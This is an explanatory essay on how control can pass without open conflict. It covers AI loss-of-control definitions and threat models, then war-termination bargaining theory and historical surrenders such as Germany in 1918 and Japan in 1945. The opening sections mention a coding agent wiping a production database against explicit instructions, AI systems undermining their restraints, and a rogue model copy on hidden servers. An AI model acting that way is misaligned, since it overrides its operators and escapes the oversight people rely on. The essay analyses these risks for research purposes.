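# Recognizing de facto loss of control when no decisive conflict occurs

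## What it means to lose control without a fight

De facto loss of control happens when real power passes from one party to another while the law, titles and daily routine stay the same. The losing party keeps its formal authority (the recognized right to decide) but loses de facto control (the ability to set goals and reliably get them carried out). Some monarchs, for example, kept the throne while someone else governed. AI researchers are interested in this pattern because people could hand control to AI systems in a similar way, through many convenient delegations and without any event that looks like a defeat.

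Losing control without a fight is hard to detect because no conflict marks the change. Suppose that one party has the formal right to command another, and the two go for years without a conflict. The party with formal authority may really be in control, so that the other obeys. The two may want the same things and have nothing to dispute. Or control may already have passed to the other party, and nobody resists because resistance would be pointless or because nobody has noticed. An observer who sees only the lack of conflict cannot tell these situations apart.

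*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its account of control with a delivery company and its truck drivers. The company has formal authority because it owns the truck, sets the route and can dismiss the driver. Suppose we extend the example so that all but one of the drivers have left, only he knows the customers, and the dispatcher has slowly learned which roads he refuses to take. He drives the route she sends each morning because she has stopped sending routes he would turn down. The log of routes ordered matches the log of routes driven, just as it did when he went wherever she told him, and as it would if they had always happened to like the same roads. To find out whether she controls the route, the dispatcher would have to order one the driver does not want and see where the truck goes. A long period without conflict may not include any such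 test.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and his co-authors complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define an entity as being in control when it can set goals that it could plausibly attain and can then attain them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that the entity desires, or a set of such states. Traveling faster than light fails the test because nobody can do it, winning the lottery fails because nobody can do it reliably without cheating, and sunrise fails because it would happen even if nobody acted. This last exclusion matters when there is no conflict, because someone who wants only what would have happened anyway gets everything she wants, and her success is no evidence that she controls anything.

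The definition separates the entity, which sets the goal, from the system, which is whatever the entity uses to reach it: a thermostat, a fleet of trucks, a civil service. Chin and colleagues write the relation as a function,

f : {all goals} × {all systems} → {yes, no},

where f(g, s) = yes means that goal g is plausible and that system s has a high chance of reaching it, though it may still fail on the day. An entity is in control of a particular goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It is in control without qualification if it only ever chooses pairs that come out as yes.

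That last condition is not sufficient on its own. The dispatcher meets it, since every route she sends gets driven, but she is not in control because she cannot freely choose g. The authors do assume free choice of goals when they call an entity "in control" without naming a goal. Judging control therefore depends heavily on whether someone can set their own goals. This is also the hardest part to observe from outside, because a log of the dispatcher's orders omits the ones she learned not to give.

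Control in this sense has four requirements, and it can fail at any of them.

To keep control, an entity must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A patient in a coma has lost this ability completely, and a parliament deadlocked on one bill has lost it in one area. Changing small goals can protect larger ones. A tourist stuck in traffic, for example, can save the holiday by booking a later flight. AI can weaken this ability without disobeying anyone. An organization that has paid heavily for a system built around one set of aims may find it too expensive to adopt different aims later.

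The system must also run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A truck driver can fail at any of these steps if low sun blinds him, if he is too drunk to react to what he sees, or if his brakes do not work. Sensing failures matter most in a study of unnoticed defeat because they disable the means of detecting them. Chin and colleagues imagine a company that pays its drivers a bonus for parcels delivered and counts deliveries by barcode scans at the customer's address. A driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. They classify this as a problem of misaligned incentives, but it is also a sensing failure because the company's figures still look excellent when parcels go missing.

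Control also requires capacity, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A system needs a range of responses wide, strong and fast enough to counter disturbances from its surroundings. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. What a system could do (its intrinsic variety) may exceed what it will do in practice (its effective variety), and only effective variety counts toward control. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. The delivery company's right to dismiss its last remaining driver is also an unused capacity.

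Finally, the goals of the subsystems must be compatible with the goals of the whole where they meet. It doesn't matter to a company if its driver wants to learn the guitar in his spare time, but it does matter if he wants to sell the cargo. If he drives off with the truck, the company has lost control to him, even though no part of the machinery has broken down. But tighter supervision can leave a driver without the discretion he needs to find his way around a closed road. An organization often has to give up some control over details to reach its larger goals, so delegation alone doesn't show that it has lost control.

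### Whose control, and at what level

The question "Who is in control?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a goal. Chin and colleagues rank goals from operational ones (deliver this parcel) through tactical and strategic ones up to ideals, the values that the other goals serve. Losing control over a lower goal does not always mean losing control over a higher one. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and a company that loses one truck can send another. But if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company also loses control over timely delivery.

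The reverse case matters more for a quiet transfer of power. A management board may keep approving every purchase while its strategy comes from software. Chin and colleagues describe firms that adopt AI-generated plans as their own objectives. Such plans tend to aim at what is easy to measure, such as revenue or market share, and the firm's stated aims can drift away from what it values even though no single decision looks like a mistake. Someone who checked only the purchases would conclude that the board was still in control.

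Whether "humans" have kept control depends on which humans are meant. A government that uses AI to tighten its hold on its citizens gains control at their expense. Control can also be lost without anyone gaining it. For example, AI tools can swamp courts with fake evidence and journals with fake submissions until neither can do its work, yet no machine is in charge afterward. This makes a loss of control without conflict harder to recognize, because people who look for a new ruler may find nobody even though the old one has stopped ruling.

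Some theorists reject the vocabulary of control altogether. Watson and Brezovec, building on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, hold that nobody can command a social system from outside. People can only disturb it and adapt to its reactions, so on that view there was never any control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods recommended in place of control, such as watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, closely resemble what they mean by control. This reply seems right, though limited. People need a word to distinguish a government whose policies usually take effect from one whose policies do not.

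A more practical difficulty is that the definition is so broad. The meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on context, and the definition applies to thermostats, drunk drivers and deadlocked parliaments. Those who proposed it accept that, by this definition, losses of control have existed for a long time. The term alone therefore doesn't indicate how bad a loss is or whether anyone can undo it.

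### The narrower usage in AI safety

Most writers on AI risk use "loss of control" more specifically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for governments, reserves the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This definition concerns control over the AI, whereas Chin and colleagues ask about control over whatever people care about. A footnote in the report excludes "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that human control erodes. The chapter covers only the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them.

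Specialists define loss of control differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passively ceding control, and mentions AI systems that gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) found a second division in the literature, between decisive loss, which is quick and overt, and accumulative loss, which builds up until a trigger brings it about. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, defines loss of control mainly as an operator no longer being able to prevent or constrain what a model does. IST's *Q&A* (2026) says that even this loss would probably not happen overnight.

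Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the most systematic attempt to sort the cases. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their monetary cost. They then graded each by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call harm that is small and easy to contain "deviation", as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain, at a cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximal and permanent, notably human extinction. They classed eight of the twelve scenarios as bounded and four, all of them extinctions, as strict.

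Stix and her co-authors set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion. They took the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. This amount scores 62 on their logarithmic scale, where $550 trillion scores 100. They do not count anything below that boundary as loss of control, and the deleted database falls far below it.

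This grading suits emergency planners, but it would miss a quiet transfer of control. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so a scenario with little visible damage and great persistence cannot appear on their chart. A handover of decisions would score near zero, however permanent it was, if the economy grew while it happened. They acknowledge part of this limitation, leaving human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain for their method and warning that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" in which nobody can say when control was lost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also notes that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction or catastrophe and might instead leave humanity alive but permanently marginal.

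### A loss that no alarm would register

A real case can count as a loss of control under one usage but not the other. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, where staff had taken eleven. Klarna let its workforce shrink. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and began to hire people again. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the company had lost capacity and with it some control over a goal it cared about, good service. It had not lost control in the narrow sense, because the assistant stayed under oversight, and the episode would not count as a loss of control on the scale of Stix and colleagues.

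Klarna recovered because there were still people to hire. But people can lose skills when they rely on AI. Chin and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists who used AI continuously became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Suppose that in some essential field nobody could any longer do the work unaided. The AI system might follow every instruction and its off switch might work, but using the switch would leave essential work undone. If that happened in one field after another, the result would be gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. A definition of loss of control limited to systems outside human oversight would exclude this. Conversely, a rogue copy of a model on hidden servers would count as a narrow loss even if farms, hospitals and elections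 went on as before.

Research on war termination, the branch of political science that studies why wars end when they do and on what terms, helps explain why a weaker party stops resisting. Losers commonly give up while they still have residual capacity, the power to go on resisting, because they no longer expect resistance to gain them enough to justify further losses. Their decision depends on what each side thinks would happen if the fighting continued, and people can form such expectations before any fighting starts. Where one side has a decisive advantage, a lead so large that both would expect it to win, the other may yield without a battle, and from outside the result looks like peace. The comparison is imperfect because a government at war knows that it has an opponent, whereas people who hand over their decisions one at a time to a helpful machine may never think of themselves as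 a side.

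## Why wars stop once the outcome is no longer in doubt

Political scientists who study how wars end usually begin by asking why anyone fights. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start to the same division of what they were fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated this waste as the central puzzle and argued that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred to fighting. That obstacle also helps explain when wars end, because the sides can settle once it disappears.

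### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory. Let x be the share that goes to A, so that A holds everything at x = 1 and B holds everything at x = 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole territory. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the territory. For two states that do not mind risk, war is then worth

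p − cA to A, and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers a peaceful share x to war if x is greater than p − cA. B would keep 1 − x, so it prefers peace if x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split in which

p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is the combined cost of the war, cA + cB, so some range exists whenever fighting is costly.

Suppose the costs are 0.1 for each side, and both sides believe that A would win with probability 0.9. A's share can then lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1. If the two sides were evenly matched, with a probability of 0.5, A's share could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Both ranges are 0.2 wide. A large imbalance of strength changes how much each side gets, but it does not by itself give them a reason to fight.

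The final split within the range depends on who can make demands. In Fearon's simplest version, A seizes a share and B can only accept the loss or go to war. If A knows B's costs, it takes p + cB, the most that B will tolerate, and B accepts. If p = 0.9 and cB = 0.1, A takes the whole territory, because war is worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 to B, the same as giving everything up. Once p + cB exceeds 1, B prefers conceding everything to fighting.

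At that point A has a decisive advantage, but B would still win almost one war in ten, and it gives up with its remaining capacity intact. The more war would harm B, the smaller the advantage A needs to make B give up. If that harm came to 0.4, B would hand over everything to an opponent with little more than a 60 percent chance of winning.

Fearon relies on three assumptions. Both sides know there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither likes to gamble with the stakes, so each would take half the territory for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. The sides can also divide what they are fighting over. This last assumption looks doubtful when two princes claim one throne, but states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006) argues that apparently indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem,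 in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it.

In the model, a state's cost of fighting, c, is relative to how much it values the prize. A state that cares little about the territory has a high c even if it would lose few soldiers.

### How disagreement removes the deal

Now suppose that A still believes p is 0.9 but B believes it is only 0.6. A insists on at least 0.8, and B will concede at most 0.7. No split satisfies both, so they fight. If pA is A's estimate of its own chance of winning and pB is B's estimate of that same chance, a deal is possible only when

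pA − pB ≤ cA + cB.

The two estimates may differ, but by no more than the war would cost the two sides together. Here they differ by 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. If the fighting raises B's estimate to 0.7, B becomes willing to concede 0.8 and the war can stop. (This assumes that continuing would still cost each side 0.1. What they have already spent is lost either way.)

| A's estimate of p | B's estimate of p | A insists on at least | B concedes at most | Result |
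|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Deal possible |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Deal possible, very unequal |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Deal just possible |

When B settles, it still thinks it has a 30% chance of winning. It has not accepted defeat, and it still disagrees with A about the odds.

Two rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of how a war would end, so a rational disagreement requires private information. Each government knows things about its own army, plans and allies that the other does not. They could in principle avoid war by sharing this information, but each also wants a good deal and so has a reason to mislead the other. A government would claim to be strong whether or not it was, so its rival learns nothing from the claim. Costly actions such as mobilizing troops are more convincing,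 because a weak state would hesitate to take them, but they can also make war more likely.

Fearon illustrates the problem with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved over the previous decade. Most historians of the war think that Japan would have accepted a compromise, but the Tsar's government saw no need to offer one to a country it considered weaker. Japan could not correct this mistake by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan would have made it less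 likely to work.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon showed that such disagreement is not strictly necessary, because uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting can have the same effect. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A can safely demand 0.7 of what is at stake. If it demands 0.9, B will accept only if its costs are high, and otherwise they will fight a war worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is the better bet whenever A thinks high costs are more likely than low ones, so A will sometimes make it and end up at war. Commitment problems can also cause a war between states that agree about everything, when one of them is growing stronger. With those additions, Blainey's point still holds, because an imbalance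 that both states recognize is not enough to cause a war without uncertainty or a commitment problem.

### What battles and offers reveal

A battle can teach what a boast cannot, because a weak army has trouble faking a victory. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning the war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. The average of the two is B's estimate of 0.6. Suppose also that a strong A would win any given battle with probability 0.8 and a weak A with probability 0.4. If A wins the first battle, B should now consider a strong A twice as likely as a weak one, and its estimate rises to

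(2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.7.

One lost battle is enough to make peace possible, even if no ground changes hands. But battles are noisy evidence. If A loses one through bad luck, B's estimate drops to 0.45 and the two sides are further from a settlement than before.

R. Harrison Wagner built this kind of learning into the theory in 2000. In his model, the two sides exchange offers while they fight, with a constant risk that one of them wins outright. He considered battlefield evidence better in some ways than anything a government could infer from its opponent's behavior in negotiations. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner added in 2002 that battles also use up limited resources, so the balance of strength can shift while the sides are learning about it. In their model, an attacker makes a series of offers without knowing how strong the defender is. A weak defender accepts a poor offer early,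 while a stronger one fights on to show that it deserves better. To solve the model, they limited the war to two battles and let the defender only accept or refuse offers.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models negotiations in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a stream of benefits. Each time one rejects a proposal, they fight a battle over one military objective. Every battle harms both sides, and a side that loses all its objectives loses everything. When both sides know the probability of winning a battle, they settle on the first offer, whatever the military position, so the randomness of battle does not cause a war by itself.

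Slantchev then assumed that one side does not know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. If both care enough about the future, events follow a definite order:

1. The uninformed side makes an offer that only a weak opponent would accept. If the opponent refuses, they fight a battle.
2. A moderately strong opponent now proposes terms that the uninformed side accepts. A very strong one demands something it knows the other will refuse, and they fight again.
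3. The uninformed side now knows that it faces a very strong opponent and makes an offer good enough to end the war.

The war therefore lasts at most two battles, though it could last longer with more than three types of opponent to tell apart. Slantchev's "principle of convergence" generalizes this result by holding that fighting stops being useful once the two sides can learn nothing more from it. They need to agree roughly on how likely the various outcomes are, but not on who would win. A government can give up without believing that it would have lost, as B did at 0.7. It can also start a war that it expects to lose, if the enemy overestimates it and will make concessions to end the fighting early.

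In this model, uncertainty benefits weak parties at the expense of strong ones, which must endure damaging delays to prove their strength. Similarly, in the worked example, A settles for 0.8 of a territory that B would have surrendered whole if it had known A's true strength.

Slantchev concluded that governments learn more from each other's offers and refusals than from battles, because a weak state would lose too much by continuing to refuse. The evidence for this is weaker than for learning on the battlefield. His model requires a side that rejects an offer to make one of its own, which he acknowledges speeds up the learning, whereas real enemies often refuse to talk until there is an armistice. Fearon had looked for leaders who, during a crisis, concluded from the other side's firmness that their own chances of winning were lower than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case. Leaders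 more often revised their views of how willing an opponent was to fight. His observation concerns crises before a war, so it doesn't count against learning from battles, but it suggests that governments rarely infer an opponent's military strength from its bargaining position.

### Why the learning can take years

Many wars last far longer than two battles. Governments can exchange offers within days, so slow diplomacy does not explain why they take years to discover what each would accept. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) examines what would happen if a government could make offers to a rebel group in rapid succession, and finds that the answer depends on what the rebels are hiding.

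If the rebels hide only how much they mind fighting, the war is short. In one of the paper's examples, the government makes an offer every month and starts out 75 percent sure that the rebels are the weaker type. The war lasts at most three months, or three days if the government makes daily offers. Any deal that tougher rebels would accept is also better for the government than fighting weaker ones, so the government has good reason to raise its offer quickly.

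The result changes if the rebels are also hiding their military strength. In one example from Fearon and Jin, the tougher rebels have a 51 percent chance of winning a fight to the finish and the weaker ones have a 49 percent chance. With monthly offers, that small difference more than doubles the average length of the war, to over four months, and triples the longest possible length, to nine months. In another example, strong rebels cannot be defeated and weak ones would hold out for three years on average. The average war then lasts more than three years and the longest lasts almost nine years.

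The rebels' strength matters so much because the government could regret a deal. If weak rebels accept generous terms, the government learns that it could have beaten them, much as a used-car buyer may learn from the seller's eagerness that the car is bad. It therefore offers such terms only if weak rebels are very unlikely to accept them. The chance of a settlement is U-shaped over time. It is high at the beginning, when weak rebels may take a modest offer, stays close to zero through a long middle period, and rises again at the end, when the government is ready to grant what strong rebels demand. Fearon and Jin derived this pattern mathematically and did not estimate it from real wars.

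Sometimes the government can also break an agreement after the rebels accept it. Weak rebels then avoid accepting any offer, because accepting would reveal their weakness and the government would demand more. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) shows that the government may then stop making serious offers altogether, and fight while it waits to see whether the rebels survive. If weak rebels would last a year on average and strong ones cannot be destroyed, a government that began 75 percent sure the rebels were weak should be 52 percent sure if they survive one year of war, and 29 percent sure if they survive two. Eventually it makes an offer that either kind of rebel would accept. From outside, the two sides appear to fight for years without bargaining and then suddenly agree.

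### How wars have actually ended

Fearon (2007), drawing on earlier work by Paul Pillar and Barbara Walter, estimates that most interstate wars and perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements. Slantchev also cites Pillar's finding that one side rarely disarms or overthrows the other completely.

For *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado assembled day-by-day records of 92 interstate wars fought between 1823 and 2003. Of the wars before 1914, 66 percent ended within a week of a peace negotiation, 15 percent ended after a decisive battle, and 20 percent ended inconclusively. The share that ended after a negotiation was 29 percent lower from 1914 on. Elsewhere, the paper gives that share as 49.5 percent before 1914 and the later drop as 54 percent, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

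These figures fit the theory, but they are not a strong test of it. A government whose army has collapsed may also sign a treaty, and the date of a negotiation does not show how much ability to fight the loser still had. A settlement also does not prove that the two sides' estimates had converged, because the sides might have stopped fighting when they ran out of money or when an outside power stepped in.

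War aims offer a more direct test. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2003) describes a single bargaining process that runs from the start of a war through the fighting to its end and consequences. If that is right, and if battles inform both sides, their demands should change with events at the front. The evidence is mixed. Goemans found that the major powers in the First World War sometimes revised their aims in response to battlefield news and sometimes failed to. Fearon and Jin cite Reiter's later work (2009), and research by Fred Iklé and Eric Min, for a pattern common to civil and interstate wars. In this pattern, the two sides fight for long periods over incompatible aims that battlefield events barely affect, then abruptly begin serious talks.

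That pattern counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which every battle slightly changes the estimates and demands change with them. It fits much better with the later models, in which a side hides what it has learned because a concession would reveal weakness. But Fearon had this pattern in mind when he built those models, so the fit doesn't independently confirm them.

Talks are a poor sign that the two sides are close to agreement. Ramos-Mercado counted an average of 2.4 negotiations per war before 1914 and 5.1 afterward. The share of negotiations that came just before a war ended fell from 20 percent to 5.6 percent.

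### Weak states that fight anyway

Ramos-Mercado found that in about a quarter of the wars he studied, one side faced an enemy with at least ten times its military capacity. His figures for change over time conflict, with the share falling from 35 to 23 percent after 1914 in one place and rising from 18 to 29 percent in another. Both pairs still average roughly a quarter when weighted by the number of wars in each period. Such unequal wars should be rare if states do not fight when both know which is stronger. He argues that ignorance cannot explain them, since Argentina's rulers surely knew in 1982 that Britain was stronger. Some of the weaker sides also got much of what they wanted. North Vietnam and the Taliban both ended up in government against the wishes of the United States.

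Ramos-Mercado also looked at unequal disputes that never became wars, which a count of wars leaves out. Before 1914, 5.4 percent of highly unequal disputes led to war, compared with 14.8 percent of the others, as the bargaining model predicts. After 1914 the figures were nearly the same, at 3.1 and 3.6 percent. These numbers probably understate how often weak states give way, because a government that concedes before anyone threatens it may never appear in a data set of disputes.

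The measure of capacity is also crude. It averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy production. A tenfold lead on this index does not necessarily give a country a 90 percent chance of winning a particular war on another continent. And the stronger side may not care much about the prize. Suppose A would win with probability 0.9, but its losses from fighting would equal half of what the prize is worth to it. A would then accept any share of the prize above 0.4. A much weaker B that suspects this has good reason to hold out, even if both agree about who is stronger.

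Uncertainty about how much the stronger side will endure can explain why an unequal war starts. It explains less convincingly why such wars last so long, because Fearon and Jin found that private information about costs alone produces only short wars. The long wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan are easier to explain if the doubt was whether the stronger army could ever eliminate its opponent, which an index of steel production and population does not measure.

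A weak state may also fight to improve its position in later disputes. Fearon suggests that the Finns and the Chechens fought larger powers partly to show that they were hard to subdue. A state with this motive may correctly expect to lose the war and still think it worth fighting.

Ramos-Mercado prefers another explanation, which partly drops the assumption that everyone is rational. In his model, each side knows the other's strength exactly, but there is a small chance that the opponent is obstinate and will never compromise, perhaps out of vengeance or ethnic hatred. A weak state that is rational can pretend to be obstinate. It may concede at the outset, especially if the two sides are very unequal. If it fights, each month it endures the losses of war makes its obstinacy more believable, and the stronger side concedes at a faster rate than the weaker one. Superior strength therefore does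 more to prevent a war than to win concessions once it has begun.

The number of available replies is a weakness of the theory. Strength, reputation, the value of the prize and the losses a war would bring are all hard to observe, so a theorist can find a hidden belief to explain almost any war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States are uncertain about each other in peacetime too, and Gartzke compares explaining why a particular dispute led to war with explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon also accepts that private information is always present and so cannot by itself explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. The model is more useful for identifying what has to change before a war can stop than for predicting when it will stop.

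### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

The models described so far treat each state as one person, but the people who decide whether to stop may have more to lose from peace than their country does. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that some leaders keep fighting a losing war because they would lose their office or their lives if defeated.

The worked example shows how this can prolong a war after all doubt has gone. Suppose both sides now agree that A would win with probability 0.9, and A offers to leave B a tenth of the territory. B as a country should accept, because continuing the war is worth nothing to it. But suppose B's ruler expects to be killed unless B wins. The ruler then has a one-in-ten chance of surviving by fighting and none by making peace. The ruler therefore fights on despite knowing the odds, and further defeats will not change that decision as long as some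 chance of victory remains.

When a ruler's interests differ from the country's, the sides' agreement about strength is not enough to end the war. Fearon set such cases aside in 1995, although he thought them very important in practice. A rationalist can bring them back into the model by treating the ruler as the party who bargains. The ruler's costs and benefits then determine the bargaining range, which may exclude a deal that would satisfy the country. The winning side could try to make a deal possible by offering the ruler safe exile, but the ruler has to believe that it will still honor the offer once the losing army has laid down its weapons. Surrender is a political decision as well as a military one, and if the ruler refuses, the war may continue until someone else on the losing side can make that decision.

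## How defeat is acknowledged, and why losers often fail to see it

Older writers on war held that fighting ends when the loser recognizes that it has lost. In a line that later scholars often repeated, the American writer H. A. Calahan said that the winner pushes a war forward but only the loser can make peace. According to American Foreign Relations, an online reference work, the sociologist Nicholas Timasheff developed the idea most fully in 1965. He described war as a way for states to measure their relative strength and concluded that the defeated side has to take the first step back to peace.

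In the bargaining model, a side can settle while it still thinks it might have won. Calahan held that peace requires the loser to acknowledge defeat, meaning that the loser itself recognizes the outcome is decided. Statistics seemed to support him, but they record what scholars concluded afterward, and the losers may have seen things differently at the time. Melvin Small and J. David Singer named a winner and a loser in almost every war in their handbook for 1816 to 1965, and George Modelski found an outright winner in about four-fifths of 100 internal wars since 1900.

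If peace depends on the loser recognizing defeat, the loser needs some way to know that the war is over. In 1961 the sociologist Lewis Coser pointed to markers, events that both sides understand as the end. Carroll's *How Wars End* (1969) lists markers such as the capture of a capital city or a charismatic leader, and the arrival of an army at some boundary.

Markers of defeat work only if both sides accept them. In *How do wars end* (2026), the historian Hew Strachan explains that an eighteenth-century battle could settle a dispute because winner and loser both thought the result gave legal rights. That understanding broke down after the French Revolution. At Sedan in 1870, the Prussians destroyed a French army and captured Emperor Napoleon III, but the French fought on without him. The Soviet Union lost three million men between June and December 1941 and also kept fighting. Shoffner, in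 *Unconditional Surrender*, a US Army monograph, therefore advises planners to find out what a particular enemy would regard as defeat.

### Trading the last battle for better terms

In *Strategic surrender* (1958), Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied why losers stop fighting before they have to. He examined four surrenders of the Second World War: France in 1940, Italy in 1943, and Germany and Japan in 1945. He defined surrender as an agreement between winner and loser "to dispense with a last round of fighting" (quoted in Oberst 1992, *Why Wars End*). A surrender is tactical when a surrounded unit gives up, and strategic when it ends the whole war.

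The loser in such a deal still has an army orderly enough to fight again, though it would probably be routed. If the loser agrees not to fight, it saves lives and the winner gets what it wants without taking casualties in another battle, so the loser can ask for something in return. Winners tend to overlook this because they assume that a beaten enemy has nothing left to offer.

France in June 1940 shows how the exchange works. German troops had taken Paris and the French army was collapsing, but France still had a powerful fleet and an overseas empire from which it could have continued the war. Under the armistice of June 22, Germany occupied the north and the Atlantic coast, while a French government kept the rest. The fleet stayed in French hands on condition that it disarmed. *Strategic Surrender* (Amrine, 1958), a magazine review of Kecskemeti's book, reports his conclusion that the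 French saved part of their sovereignty and the Germans avoided time-consuming final operations. Kecskemeti also found that some French ministers had mixed or even corrupt motives, so the deal was not simply a calculation of the national interest.

Even in May 1945, Germany still had some control over how its forces surrendered. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who took over after Hitler's death, let troops surrender readily to the British and Americans while others kept fighting the Soviets in the east. Between 2.5 and 3 million soldiers and civilians escaped the Soviet advance during his short time in office.

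Recognizing defeat early therefore helps the loser, which can bargain with its fleet only while it still has one. Kecskemeti also considered an extreme case in which one country could destroy another's significant military forces in a first strike. The weaker country might then surrender without fighting. Amrine pointed out that its bargaining power would be close to zero, because it would have almost no residual capacity to give up.

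### An army that came home undefeated

A country's people, armed forces and government may recognize defeat, and be ready for peace, at different times. Strachan takes this three-part distinction from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who associated war with the people's passions, the armed forces' dealings with chance, and the government's reasoning. Princes in Spain and Italy, for example, negotiated with Napoleon in the hope of saving their thrones, while their subjects, who had to live with French occupation, went on resisting.

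In Germany in 1918, the generals acknowledged defeat privately before the public knew of it. On September 29, General Erich Ludendorff, who largely directed the German war effort, told the country's leaders that they had to seek an armistice at once. Germany's enemies could not see the defeat clearly either. Doughty (2021), in *France and the Armistice of 1918 (Part II)*, notes that on November 7, four days before the armistice, French intelligence was still reporting German preparations for "a supreme struggle of unknown duration."

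Matthias Erzberger, a civilian politician, led the German delegation and signed the armistice. Strachan observes that the army was still in France, intact and claiming to be undefeated. In December the new head of government, Friedrich Ebert, told returning troops in Berlin that no enemy had overcome them. In November 1919 Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who had commanded the army with Ludendorff, repeated to a parliamentary inquiry the claim that it had been stabbed in the back. Nationalists blamed civilians, socialists and Jews for the defeat, and in August 1921 right-wing assassins killed Erzberger.

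Coser's markers help explain why so many Germans could believe this story. The enemy had not captured Berlin. The Kaiser had gone into exile because of a revolution at home, and the front still ran through France and Belgium. People saw an army marching home in good order and a civilian's signature on the armistice. The commanders who had privately asked for the armistice had good reason to let others take the blame.

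Some Germans and several British commentators argued instead that the Allied blockade had caused the revolution, which in turn had caused the defeat. Strachan says historians still dispute both causal claims. If the argument is right, the war was lost partly through hunger and exhaustion at home, which are much harder to recognize as a military defeat than a lost battle.

The Allies wanted the Second World War to end more clearly than the First. At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that they would demand the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. Strachan explains the policy partly as a way to hold the alliance together and partly as a response to the failed peace of 1919. Kecskemeti objected that the policy could defeat its own purpose, because if the winners refuse to deal with an enemy government and wait for it to fall, there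 may be nobody left with the authority to surrender.

### A surrender that did not use the word

On August 15, 1945, Emperor Hirohito told the Japanese people by radio that his government had accepted the Allies' joint declaration. The declaration demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces, but the emperor did not use the word "surrender." He said the war had developed "not necessarily to Japan's advantage." He spoke in formal court language that many listeners found hard to follow, and some understood him only when an announcer or a neighbor explained it.

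Koutsoukis (2025), in *Legitimising international orders*, argues that historians exaggerate how clean a break surrender is. He describes it as a long process in which a society adjusts to its loss of power while trying to keep its pride, often using familiar symbols. In his surrender broadcast, Hirohito asked his people to endure the unendurable. He said he wished to preserve the *kokutai*, the traditional character of the Japanese state, and presented the end of the war as a way to save human civilization from extinction. The Americans left him on the throne, and between 1946 and 1952 he toured the country as a more approachable figure. Koutsoukis thinks this continuity helped the Japanese accept the occupation and its reforms.

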